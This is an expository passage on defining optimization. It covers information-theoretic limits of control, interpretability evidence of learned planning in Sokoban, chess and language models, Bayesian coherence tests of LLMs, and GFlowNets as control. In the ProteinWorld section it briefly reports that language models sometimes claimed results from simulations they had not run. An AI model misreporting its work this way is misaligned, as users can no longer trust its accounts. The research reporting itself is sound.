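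Another candidate measure counts each extra unit of expected utility as one bit. It comes from Wentworth, who showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to bringing the world closer to a distribution that favours better outcomes. But the units of utility are arbitrary, so halving the unit doubles the number of bits for the same improvement.

A commenter proposed counting standard deviations of improvement over the baseline instead of bits. The best stock level is about 1.2 standard deviations better than the default average. Changes of scale and outcomes that never happen don't affect this measure, but it still needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* ends without recommending a measure. Later in 2023, a formal version of its list of desired properties turned out to be impossible to satisfy in full.

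### Systems that recover from disturbance

Alex Flint's 2020 definition of an optimizing system is based on recovery from disturbances rather than the improbability of outcomes. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, a tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one while they roll changes where they all stop.

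Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². It starts with a guess, computes the slope at that point, and takes a step downhill. If the guess is 1 and each step is 0.05 times the slope, the next estimates are 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, on the way to 1.414. If someone then changes the estimate in the computer's memory to 0.5, the next two estimates are 0.675 and 0.88, and the program still ends up at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this.

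The basin excludes some points. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stays there, and from 5 it jumps to −18 and then keeps moving further away. Flint's definition allows for this, since every optimizing system has some disturbance it can't recover from.

One reader objected that some optimizers don't iterate. To minimize (x − 3)², a program can set the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solve for x = 3. It solves the optimization problem without keeping a running estimate that anyone could disturb. Another reader pointed out that the size of the basin depends on how one describes the system. Adding a thousand useless variables that the program always resets to zero makes the basin enormous, much as adding sea monsters lengthened the list of hypotheses.

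A network that answers in one pass is not an optimizing system by Flint's definition. Flint gives the example of a network that identifies faces in a single pass. If someone changes a number halfway through the ranker's calculation, the network has no tendency to correct the list.

Suppose the program that scores every combination goes down the list once and keeps the best hypothesis so far. If someone replaces that hypothesis with a poor one, the program will still find the best hypothesis if it hasn't reached it yet, but it won't go back if it has already passed it. A Markov chain, which keeps moving among the hypotheses, will recover in either case. By this definition, the chain is a better example of optimization than the exhaustive search, even though the exhaustive search gives the exact answer.

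The whole fishery, which works like a thermostat when the regulator acts on the reports, may well qualify. The target is the stock level she aims for, and the basin includes every level from which the fish can still recover. Flint doesn't think one can always identify a part of such a system that does the optimizing. A person needs a liver to earn money, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is optimizing their income.

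The ranker is less passive than a liver, though. Turning up a thermostat's dial keeps a room warmer, but so does tampering with its thermometer so that it reads too low. Similarly, a ranker that always put overfishing too far down the list could cause the fish stock to settle at a lower level, even if nobody had changed the regulator's target.

### The information a controller needs

A regulator can't correct a decline she doesn't know about. A theorem from control theory gives this limit in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Four equally likely stock levels have an entropy of 2 bits, and a level that is certain has 0.

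Engineers distinguish open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system, from closed-loop control, which uses feedback. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that closed-loop control can lower a system's entropy by at most the best open-loop reduction plus the information the controller gathers:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, best) + I(X; C)

Here X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the controller's setting. I(X; C) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

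Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, which the controller can flip or leave alone. Neither action lowers the entropy if the controller doesn't measure the switch first. If it does, it gathers 1 bit and flips the switch only when it's at 1, so the switch always ends at 0 and the entropy falls by 1 bit. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), adds an unreliable sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the controller gathers only 0.53 bits, and the entropy falls by the same amount.

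The fish example can work the same way. Suppose the four equally likely stock levels are numbered 1 to 4, and each quota moves the stock up or down by a fixed number of levels. No single quota can make the stock more predictable, because it shifts all four possible levels by the same amount. If the regulator learns only whether the stock is in the lower or upper half, she has 1 bit of information. She can then move a low stock up one level and a high stock down one, which always leaves it at level 2 or 3 and reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1. She needs both bits to bring the stock to the same level every time.

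The proof treats the controller, once the sensor has given a reading, as an open-loop controller that faces only the states consistent with that reading. It can then lower the entropy by at most the best open-loop reduction. Any further reduction must come from the reading itself, which on average lowers the entropy by the mutual information.

*Proof Explained*, which walks through the theorem, stresses that the best open-loop entropy reduction is the best for any starting distribution, not just the actual one. For example, a lock might reset to zero if someone enters its current code and scramble itself if they enter anything else. Someone who doesn't know the code will probably scramble the lock, so its entropy may rise. If the baseline used only this starting distribution, it would be negative, and a person who could read the code would exceed the theorem's limit. But when the starting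 code is certain, even an action chosen without reading it can leave the entropy at 0, so the correct baseline isn't negative.

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), which applies such ideas to reducing drag in turbulent flow, gives the mutual information alone as the limit for one step of control. That limit is correct for the switch, but not when a blind action can lower the entropy.

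In these terms, the ranker is part of the regulator's sensor. If she doesn't read its report, she is an open-loop controller. Reading it can help her only as far as it contains information about the state of the sea that she didn't already have. The 10 bits for picking the top hypothesis out of 1,024 measure how rare that choice is, which is a different quantity. A report about the causes of a past decline may contain little information about how many fish there are now.

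The theorem also does not depend on preferences. A regulator who reliably drove the stock to the worst of the four levels would lower its entropy by 2 bits, but she would score 0 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, which ranks outcomes by her preferences.

Entropy reduction can still show that a controller has information. In one game from *Proof Explained*, a computer picks a random string of five bits and replaces it with all zeros if the player guesses it. A player who sees the first four bits can lower the entropy by 2.17 bits, while a player who sees none can lower it by at most 1 bit. An observer can conclude that the first player has at least 1.17 bits of information, although the true figure is 4. Having information doesn't imply a larger reduction, however, because a ranker can have plenty of information about the sea without using any of it to steer.

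A real regulator has to keep the stock steady year after year while the weather disturbs it. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for steady control of this kind, the controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would initially grow if the control stopped.

If a bit flips at random once a second on average, a controller needs at least about 0.49 bits of information per second to keep it at 0 for 70% of the time. The controller that needs the least information deliberately makes some errors, flipping the bit to 1 about 0.43 times a second while it is at 0. Avoiding all such errors takes more information than the 70% target requires. Likewise, a regulator who tolerates some variation in a fish stock can manage with less informative reports than one who wants the same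 number of fish every year.

### The state of the definition in 2026

*Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, states that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted and that people tend to rely on recognizing one when they see it. The page treats this gap as a core research problem because the danger of powerful AI comes from how strongly it can optimize its environment.

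The page lists cases that a definition of optimization has to handle. Whatever a system ends up doing, someone can claim afterward that this was its target. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl satisfies most definitions, though it seems a trivial example. Dovetail's researchers are inclined to accept the ball as an optimizer and to look for what makes agents a more interesting kind. Many physical systems eventually spread out over all the states available to them, so their optimization can only be temporary.

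Suppose that a permanent ban on fishing would bring the stock to its natural maximum from any of the four levels. The ban needs no surveys, yet it lowers the entropy by 2 bits, so Touchette and Lloyd's theorem can't show that another regulator who achieves the same reduction knows anything about the sea. A 2026 extension makes some progress on connecting information with goals. Instead of measuring the reduction in entropy, it compares the outcomes with a goal distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and adds a correction term. If the goal is a healthy stock and a decent catch, the ban no longer does well. If no blind policy can come close enough to that goal, a regulator who does must have information about the sea.

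The extension still needs someone to supply the goal, and it detects only information about the current state. *Proof Explained* lists as an open question whether a similar theorem could show that a controller models how its environment works. For example, a regulator might know exactly how many fish there are but not know what a smaller quota would do.

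## Do trained networks search through hypotheses inside?

Researchers can't tell from bits whether a network searches, so they have to look at its activations, the numbers its units compute as it processes an input.

"Selection" implies that there are candidates and a score. Evidence that a network selects internally would therefore need to show that its activations represent several candidates at once, that each candidate has a score, and that the output changes in the expected way when an experimenter alters a score.

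Suppose that halfway through its calculation, the fish-stock network has one number for overfishing and another for warm water. If an engineer raises the first number and overfishing moves to the top of the list, that number is part of the network's ranking criterion. Another network might have learned only that a shortage of young fish goes with warm water, and never represent an alternative before it reaches its answer. It would still output 1,024 probabilities, because its last layer has a place for each. Changing a number in the last layer would change the output of either network, so the evidence has to come from earlier layers.

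Researchers mostly use two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. An intervention changes the activations while the network runs, which tests whether they affect the output.

### Routes in a box-pushing game

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in search program or a built-in model of what each move does. The network runs its three layers three times before each move.

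They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Similar probes predicted the player's own steps. Each probe had only 160 parameters and saw the activations for a single square, so it had little room to solve the puzzle itself. These probes did far better than probes that saw the board instead of the activations.

Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a short but blocked route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. The predictions improved when Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of calculation.

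They then tried to change the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. The network normally takes the short route. They added the pattern of activations that a probe reads as "never" along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of attempts in which the network then solved the level by the long route.

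| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, learned patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns came from untrained probes, and their results varied widely between probes. The learned patterns worked much better, so the plans affect the moves. The evidence that the network evaluates rival plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which a plan improved.

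*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the weights of a network with the same design. The network stores routes in grids that have one number per square. A high number in a "right" grid means a box on that square will go right. Changing the numbers for boxes led the player to make a different move in 86% of 10,000 cases.

In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, with similar strength. But the weights make different directions on the same square suppress each other, so the slightly stronger route soon shut off the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This network therefore has rival candidates, a strength for each, and a mechanism that selects the stronger one. Four more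 networks, trained from different random starting points, had the same mechanism.

The analysis also shows that the network ranks routes by a criterion closer to "connects first" than to "shortest". The player lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so shorter routes scored higher, but the strength of a route doesn't encode its length. Routes grow by a few squares per round, so a short one usually connects first and then suppresses its rivals. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the player take the longer of two routes. The two criteria usually agree, just as heading for doors and heading for red things agreed in the training mazes.

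Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference benign. They also conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and therefore that such agents exist. Their claim that it has learned a value function needs some care, since they acknowledge that the numbers don't behave like those of a standard value function.

All this internal selection serves a controller. The candidates are the network's own future moves, and a route is good if it will get the box to its target when the player follows it. A hypothesis about why the fish declined, by contrast, is true or false whether or not anyone chooses it.

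### Look-ahead in chess

Earlier evidence came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong engine, had learned to look ahead by itself. Activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of move, and some parts of the network passed information between the squares of later and earlier moves. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

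That figure is for positions in which Leela finds a single best line, so it shows that the network represents a continuation, but not that it compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, although the network's behaviour varied a lot between positions.

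Even a search that works may not determine the output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analysis on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or something had overridden it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If the same happened in a hypothesis ranker, engineers could find a score for each hypothesis and still miss part of the ranking criterion.

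### Rhymes and diagnoses in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so it might start the second line of a couplet without a planned rhyme and look for one only at the end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the network from "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept. They traced how these features influenced each other, then checked the results by altering features in the original network.

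In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line leading to "habit". Suppressing them had this effect only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

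They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the method missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one. They say their tracing gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they have tried, and that the examples they highlight are among the successes.

Later researchers used simpler methods on more models. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts planning as successful only if an early representation of a word helps cause that word, and the words before it make that word more likely. Steering activations in *What's the plan?* changed both rhymes and answers to questions in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three model families, and more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them.

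These results needn't conflict. An experimenter may be able to push a model towards a rhyme by changing activations that the model doesn't normally rely on. A model can also rhyme without planning, by attending to the first line when it reaches the rhyming word.

We learn little about explanations of data from the work on rhymes, or from the Sokoban and chess experiments. The nearest thing to hypothesis search in these studies is a medical case from Lindsey and colleagues. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, pain in her upper right abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests. The researchers asked which other symptom to check for, and the model's answer was visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active, as were features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile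 ducts. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

Here the network represented two explanations of the same data, and when the researchers suppressed the first, the answer changed to fit the second. Lindsey and colleagues stress that this is a single, simple case with textbook symptoms. It's also unclear whether a feature's strength tracks the probability of a diagnosis. In a case of sudden headache, features for meningitis became active even though meningitis wasn't particularly likely. In another case, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model took into account how likely chest pain would be under each of two heart conditions, which Bayes' rule requires.

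### Several candidates in one vector

Some newer models do part of their reasoning without words. An ordinary reasoning model writes down a step and reads it back before continuing. In latent reasoning, the model instead takes a vector of its own activations as input. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that this might help with search because a written word commits the model to one continuation, while a vector could in principle encode several. In a maze, one vector could represent every junction one step away, and the next vector every junction two steps away. This would be breadth-first search, which explores all the nearer places before any farther ones.

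*MUX* (2026) trains models on vectors that combine several tokens and shows that one such vector can carry out a whole step of breadth-first search. The method beat strong alternatives on two search benchmarks. The paper says the vectors represent "multiple hypotheses", but here a hypothesis is a possible path through a problem rather than an explanation of data.

A model that can hold several candidates at once may not do so. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) compared models with no extra training, models fine-tuned for latent reasoning, and models trained from scratch to do latent reasoning on a particular task. Only those trained from scratch showed signs of holding several candidates at once. In the others, the candidates collapsed or went unused, and the models used shortcuts to reach the answer.

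Signs of search can mislead. In Coconut, an early latent-reasoning method, probability first spreads over several places in a graph and then narrows towards the right path, which looks like breadth-first search. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) re-examines this behaviour and argues that such patterns aren't enough to establish the mechanism behind them.

### Do language models update as a Bayesian would?

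One can also compare a network's stated probabilities with the correct ones, without examining its internals. If they match in many different cases, its ranking criterion is close to the posterior in those cases, whatever the mechanism. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reviews earlier work of this kind. Networks trained specifically for Bayesian inference can approximate it, but general-purpose language models have shown faults, such as weighting evidence by its position in the prompt.

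Their own tests began with coherence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that warm water contributed to the decline in fish and 0.5 that it didn't. Someone who treated those probabilities as fair prices would pay 60 cents for a bet that it did and 50 cents for a bet that it didn't, with each bet paying one euro if it wins. They would spend 1.10 euros and get exactly one back either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

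Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in 30 forecasting scenarios. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, they found violations more than half the time for almost every model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller open model. The researchers suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared between conversations. If so, a language model may not have one fixed ranking of hypotheses to discover.

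They then tested updating in two settings, ProteinWorld and Twenty Questions. ProteinWorld is a set of invented worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior and all the distributions needed to work out the likelihoods, so the model's answer can be compared with a correct posterior. In Twenty Questions, the model tries to identify an animal. The researchers took the likelihoods from the model itself, so they were testing whether its conclusions followed from its own judgements, which could still be wrong.

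Models that answered without reasoning first did badly in both. The probability they gave to the true answer fell more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian program, which also chose its own experiments. However, the newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. An agency that wanted only the leading cause might never notice this error, but it would matter when the agency had to decide how much to spend on checking the other causes.

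Reasoning made a large difference. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the newer models came very close to the exact posterior, and one of them matched the Bayesian program throughout. Most remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. In Twenty Questions, the same model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the likelihoods, so a solver has to estimate them by simulation. The models recognized this but couldn't run simulations, and they sometimes reported results from simulations they hadn't run. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

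In these successes, the models worked more like the program that scores every combination than the network that answers in one pass. The researchers gave them the prior and the ingredients of the likelihoods, and the models worked through the calculation in text or code. A model asked why the herring declined in a real sea has no such specification and must supply its own likelihoods. The ProteinWorld results don't show how good those would be.

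### A tournament of hypotheses

Some systems rank hypotheses explicitly. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which several agents, all based on the language model Gemini, work on a scientist's research goal. Some agents propose hypotheses, and others criticize or refine them. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in a tournament and gives them Elo ratings, like those used for chess players. A win raises a hypothesis's rating by more if its opponent was rated higher. A hypothesis rated 200 points above another is expected to win about three in four contests between them.

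This is selection in Demski's sense, because a losing hypothesis uses only computing time. Anyone with access to the tournament can see the candidates and their ratings, but the ratings come from Gemini's judgements, and the reasons for those judgements are partly hidden. The results were affected by positional bias, an unintended tendency to favour a hypothesis because of where it appears in the prompt. Gottweis and colleagues found that having the ranking agent stage a scientific debate reduced this bias and improved the ranking.

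By default, the system looks for hypotheses that are plausible, novel, testable and safe, so its intended criterion also differs from a posterior. Overfishing would score low on novelty even if it were the most probable cause of the decline.

Across 203 research goals, Gemini rated hypotheses higher as Co-Scientist spent more time computing, but Gottweis and colleagues note that these ratings don't rest on independent ground truth. They also asked experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is the top. The average over four places is 2.5, so its lead was small.

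Laboratory tests gave some independent evidence. Oncologists chose five existing drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked candidates for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. Of three further drugs with no earlier evidence of working against this disease, one was clearly effective. It worked on the most sensitive leukaemia cells at about one-eighteenth of the concentration needed for non-leukaemia cells. So the system can find promising candidates, but how well it ranks them is harder to judge, because the experts picked from the top of the list and did not compare those drugs with any from the bottom.

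### What researchers have observed

The clearest evidence of a learned ranking criterion comes from a network that plays Sokoban. Researchers found the criterion in the network's weights, saw that it determined which rival candidate was selected, and used it to change the network's moves. There is much less direct evidence that networks rank explanations of data. The pre-eclampsia case shows that a language model can represent rival diagnoses and that changing one affects its answer, but nobody has shown that the model ranks them by anything like posterior probability.

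It is still an assumption that a one-pass ranker like the agency's has an internal score. The fish example would make a good experiment because its exact posterior is available. Researchers could probe the network's earlier layers for a value corresponding to each hypothesis, compare those values with the posterior, and then change one of the values to see whether the ranked list also changes.

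## If a network builds hypotheses step by step, is that control?

The fish-stock network assigns probabilities to all 1,024 combinations of causes at once. With a hundred possible causes there would be about 10^30 combinations, and no network could have an output for each. A network could instead build one hypothesis at a time, starting with an empty list, adding warm water, perhaps adding disease, and then stopping. Each step narrows what the finished hypothesis can be, and the network can't undo a step, much as a missile can't undo a turn.

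The best-known method of this kind is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to design drug molecules. A program could predict with little computation how well a molecule would bind to a protein, but the predictions were uncertain, so a laboratory would want a varied batch to test. Standard reinforcement learning is bad at producing such a batch because it looks for the policy (the rule that gives the probability of each next step) with the highest expected reward, and that policy produces the single best-scoring molecule every time. A GFlowNet learns a policy that produces each molecule with a probability proportional to its reward.

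The reward can be any positive number. If the agency uses prior times likelihood, sampling in proportion to reward means sampling from the posterior.

### A tree with three hypotheses

Suppose prior times likelihood is 0.04 for hypothesis A, 0.03 for B and 0.01 for C. Only the proportions matter, so the rewards can be 4, 3 and 1. The first step is a choice between two branches. One leads only to A, and the other to a second choice between B and C.

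The flow in the name works like water in pipes. Four units leave at A, three at B and one at C, so eight must enter at the top. Each of the two branches carries four. The policy chooses each pipe with probability proportional to its flow.

| Hypothesis | Reward | First step | Second step | Probability of sampling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1/2 | none | 1/2 |
| B | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| C | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

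A reward maximizer would choose A every time, even though the posterior gives A only an even chance of being true.

Engineers can move a GFlowNet towards that behaviour by raising the rewards to a power before training. Squaring them gives 16, 9 and 1, and the network then samples A 62% of the time. Raising them to the tenth power increases this to 95%.

The flow through a branch is the total reward of all the hypotheses beyond it. If the first step decides whether overfishing contributed, the posterior probability that it did is the flow into the "yes" branch divided by the total flow.

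### The condition that training enforces

Anyone can add up the flows for three hypotheses, but for 10^30 a neural network has to estimate them. A widely used way to train it is trajectory balance, which comes from Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*. A trajectory is a complete sequence of steps from the empty object to a finished one. For every trajectory that ends in an object x, a perfectly trained network satisfies

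Z × (product of all P_F) = R(x) × (product of all P_B)

R(x) is the reward of x, and Z is the total reward of all objects. P_F is the probability of each forward step. P_B is the probability of each step in reverse, meaning the probability that a state was reached from a particular predecessor. In a tree, every state has only one predecessor, so P_B is always 1. For hypothesis B, the condition is 8 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3, which holds.

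The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Suppose the network correctly estimates the total as 8 but chooses B and C equally often. The left side is then 2 for both, which is too low for B, with a loss of 0.16, and too high for C, with a loss of 0.48. Training would move probability from C to B.

Whitammer and colleagues proved that a network with zero loss on every trajectory samples hypotheses exactly in proportion to their reward. Z then equals the evidence, the sum that makes exact Bayesian inference hard. The network learns Z as a single adjustable number, and each training step needs the reward of only one hypothesis.

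### Several routes to the same hypothesis

The order of the causes in a hypothesis doesn't matter. The network can reach "overfishing and warm water" by adding either cause first, so more than one route can lead to the same hypothesis, and the possible routes don't form a tree.

Suppose the network can build only three hypotheses, all with a reward of 1. If it starts with overfishing, it can add illegal catches or warm water. If it starts with warm water, it can add overfishing or disease. Two of the four routes lead to "overfishing and warm water". A method that treats every route as a separate object gives each route a probability of 1/4. It therefore samples "overfishing and warm water" half the time and each of the other hypotheses a quarter of the time, although all three have the same reward. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and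 colleagues, 2024) illustrates this bias with small molecules on a graph of the same shape.

In general, such a method samples an object in proportion to its reward times the number of routes that lead to it. A combination of five causes has 120 possible orders, while a single cause has one, so the agency's network would strongly favour complicated explanations. Bengio and colleagues point out that large molecules would be favoured over small ones for the same reason.

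P_B corrects this by dividing an object's reward among its routes. If the reward for "overfishing and warm water" is split equally between its two routes, the total flow is 3 and each first step carries 1.5. After starting with overfishing, the network adds illegal catches with probability 2/3 and warm water with probability 1/3. "Overfishing and illegal catches" then has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. "Overfishing and warm water" gets 1/2 × 1/3 from each route, also totaling 1/3.

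With a 90–10 split, the network would take one route more often than the other, but the probabilities of the finished hypotheses would still be the same. Many different ways of steering the construction therefore lead to the same selection.

Some problems don't need a correction. If the network has to answer yes or no for each of ten causes, in any order, all 1,024 combinations have the same number of routes, so the bias cancels out. If the order is fixed, the routes form a tree, with one route to each combination.

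### The same policy as a solution to a control problem

In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, a policy maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of its choices. Entropy here uses natural logarithms, which are more convenient than the base-2 logarithms used earlier.

If the final reward in the same tree is the logarithm of 4, 3 or 1, a policy that always chooses A scores ln 4 = 1.39 and gets no entropy bonus. The GFlowNet's policy has an average reward of 1.11, but its entropy adds 0.97, for a total of 2.08. This equals ln 8, the logarithm of the total flow. No policy can score higher, so sampling from the posterior is the best solution to this control problem.

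Researchers knew this for trees but thought it failed when routes join. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) showed that it still holds if every step also earns a reward of ln P_B. In the example with three equally good hypotheses, each route to "overfishing and warm water" then loses 0.69, which offsets the advantage of having two routes. The optimal policy is then the GFlowNet's policy, and the value of a partial hypothesis (in reinforcement learning, the best total still obtainable from there) is the logarithm of its flow.

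Tiapkin and colleagues also proved that a policy falls short of the best possible score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution over routes and the correct one. Always choosing A falls short by 0.69. Entropy-regularized methods had done badly on molecules in the 2021 experiments, which Tiapkin and colleagues explain by saying that those experiments left out the step rewards and gave the entropy bonus the wrong weight. With both corrected, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm found more distinct groups of good molecules than the GFlowNet methods they compared it with.

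Deleu and colleagues generalized the correction and showed that the two fields had independently invented some of the same algorithms. With the corrected reward, trajectory balance has the same loss, up to a constant factor, as path consistency learning, an older method.

The proofs of this equivalence assume that each step has only one possible result, which is safe when the step adds a cause to a list but not when it changes a quota. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) notes that the proofs concern the entropy-regularized objective, which differs from the goal of standard reinforcement learning. In a tree, though, a single setting, the weight of the entropy bonus, connects the two objectives. Halving that weight has the same effect as squaring the rewards, and at a weight of zero the policy always chooses A.

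### Inferring an action from a wish

Conversely, one can solve a control problem by doing inference. *A Unified View of Algorithms for Path Planning Using Probabilistic Inference* (2021) traces the idea in path planning to a 2003 paper by Attias. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that a program using this approach infers which actions are consistent with both how the system behaves and the desired outcome. One version, active inference, began as a theory of the brain. It describes the goal as a set of preferred future observations, so it needs no separate reward function.

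Suppose the regulator can cut, keep or raise the quota, and the chance of a healthy stock next year is 0.8, 0.4 or 0.1 respectively. She treats the three quotas as equally likely at first, then conditions on the stock being healthy. Bayes' rule gives the quotas probabilities of 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08. If she draws a quota from this distribution and announces it, she is controlling the stock, though not very reliably.

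A historian who knew that the stock had been healthy, but not which quota had been in force, would get the same three numbers from the same calculation. Those numbers would be beliefs about the past and wouldn't affect the stock. So we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a system is doing selection or control. We also need to know whether the condition is something observed or something wanted, and how the answer is used.

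### Control of the steps, selection of the hypothesis

Formally, a GFlowNet that samples explanations of the survey is a controller. It has states, actions and a value for each state, and its policy optimally solves a control problem. Its early choices also limit its later ones, because a run that takes A's branch can't reach B.

The network controls a partly finished list in a computer's memory. The agency can discard the list and start again, and another run takes only computing time. If the agency runs the network 1,000 times, it should get A about 500 times, B about 375 times and C about 125 times, and it can rank them by these counts. By Demski's offline test, the ranker is doing selection, because only the final ranking matters.

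A single run is an unusual kind of selection, though, because half the time it returns something other than the best hypothesis, and it need not compare any finished hypotheses before returning one. Whitammer and colleagues stress that the network explores while it learns, instead of searching each time it generates an object. The trained sampler therefore isn't an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition unless it has also learned to search internally.

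The network can accurately be called both a controller and a selector, because it controls the construction of a hypothesis and the agency uses it to select among hypotheses. Calling it a reinforcement learning agent would also be defensible, but we couldn't tell from that label whether the network affects the sea.

### Causal graphs

Causal graphs show which variables affect which, and a network can build one by adding arrows one at a time. The agency's graph might have an arrow from water temperature to larvae and another from fishing to adult fish. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) used a GFlowNet to approximate the posterior over such graphs. The method could learn from both experiments and observations, and it closely approximated the exact posterior on small graphs.

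*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) went further by using a single network to sample both the arrows and the numbers that describe how each variable depends on its causes. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains the theory and its use in learning such structures.

Deleu and colleagues used graphs of five variables to test the equivalence with reinforcement learning. There are 29,281 such graphs, few enough to calculate the exact posterior. The pairs of algorithms that should be equivalent in theory performed very similarly.

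In all this work, a good graph fits the existing data and has a reasonable prior. Even when the data come from experiments, the sampler's reward doesn't depend on anything that happens after it draws the graph.

### Chains of reasoning

A language model writes from left to right, so there is only one route to each text and the tree case applies. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) treated a chain of reasoning as a hidden explanation that connects a question to its answer, and fine-tuned a language model to sample such chains from their posterior. The sampled chains were diverse, which helped when combining their answers.

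Later work applied the idea to the large-scale training of reasoning models. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, trained models to produce each chain with a probability proportional to

(probability under the original model) × exp(β × reward)

The original model acts as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood. The number β sets how strongly the reward counts. The reported average gains on mathematics benchmarks were 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, two standard methods that maximize reward.

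The explanation for these gains is uncertain. FlowRL learns the total Z with a small extra network. When Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, replaced that network's output with random noise, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. In a separate test on an artificial target with three peaks, FlowRL's samples were close to uniform and missed the peaks. The learned Z is essential in the theory but seems to have contributed nothing here. The network that estimated it started from random weights and had only a few hundred training steps.

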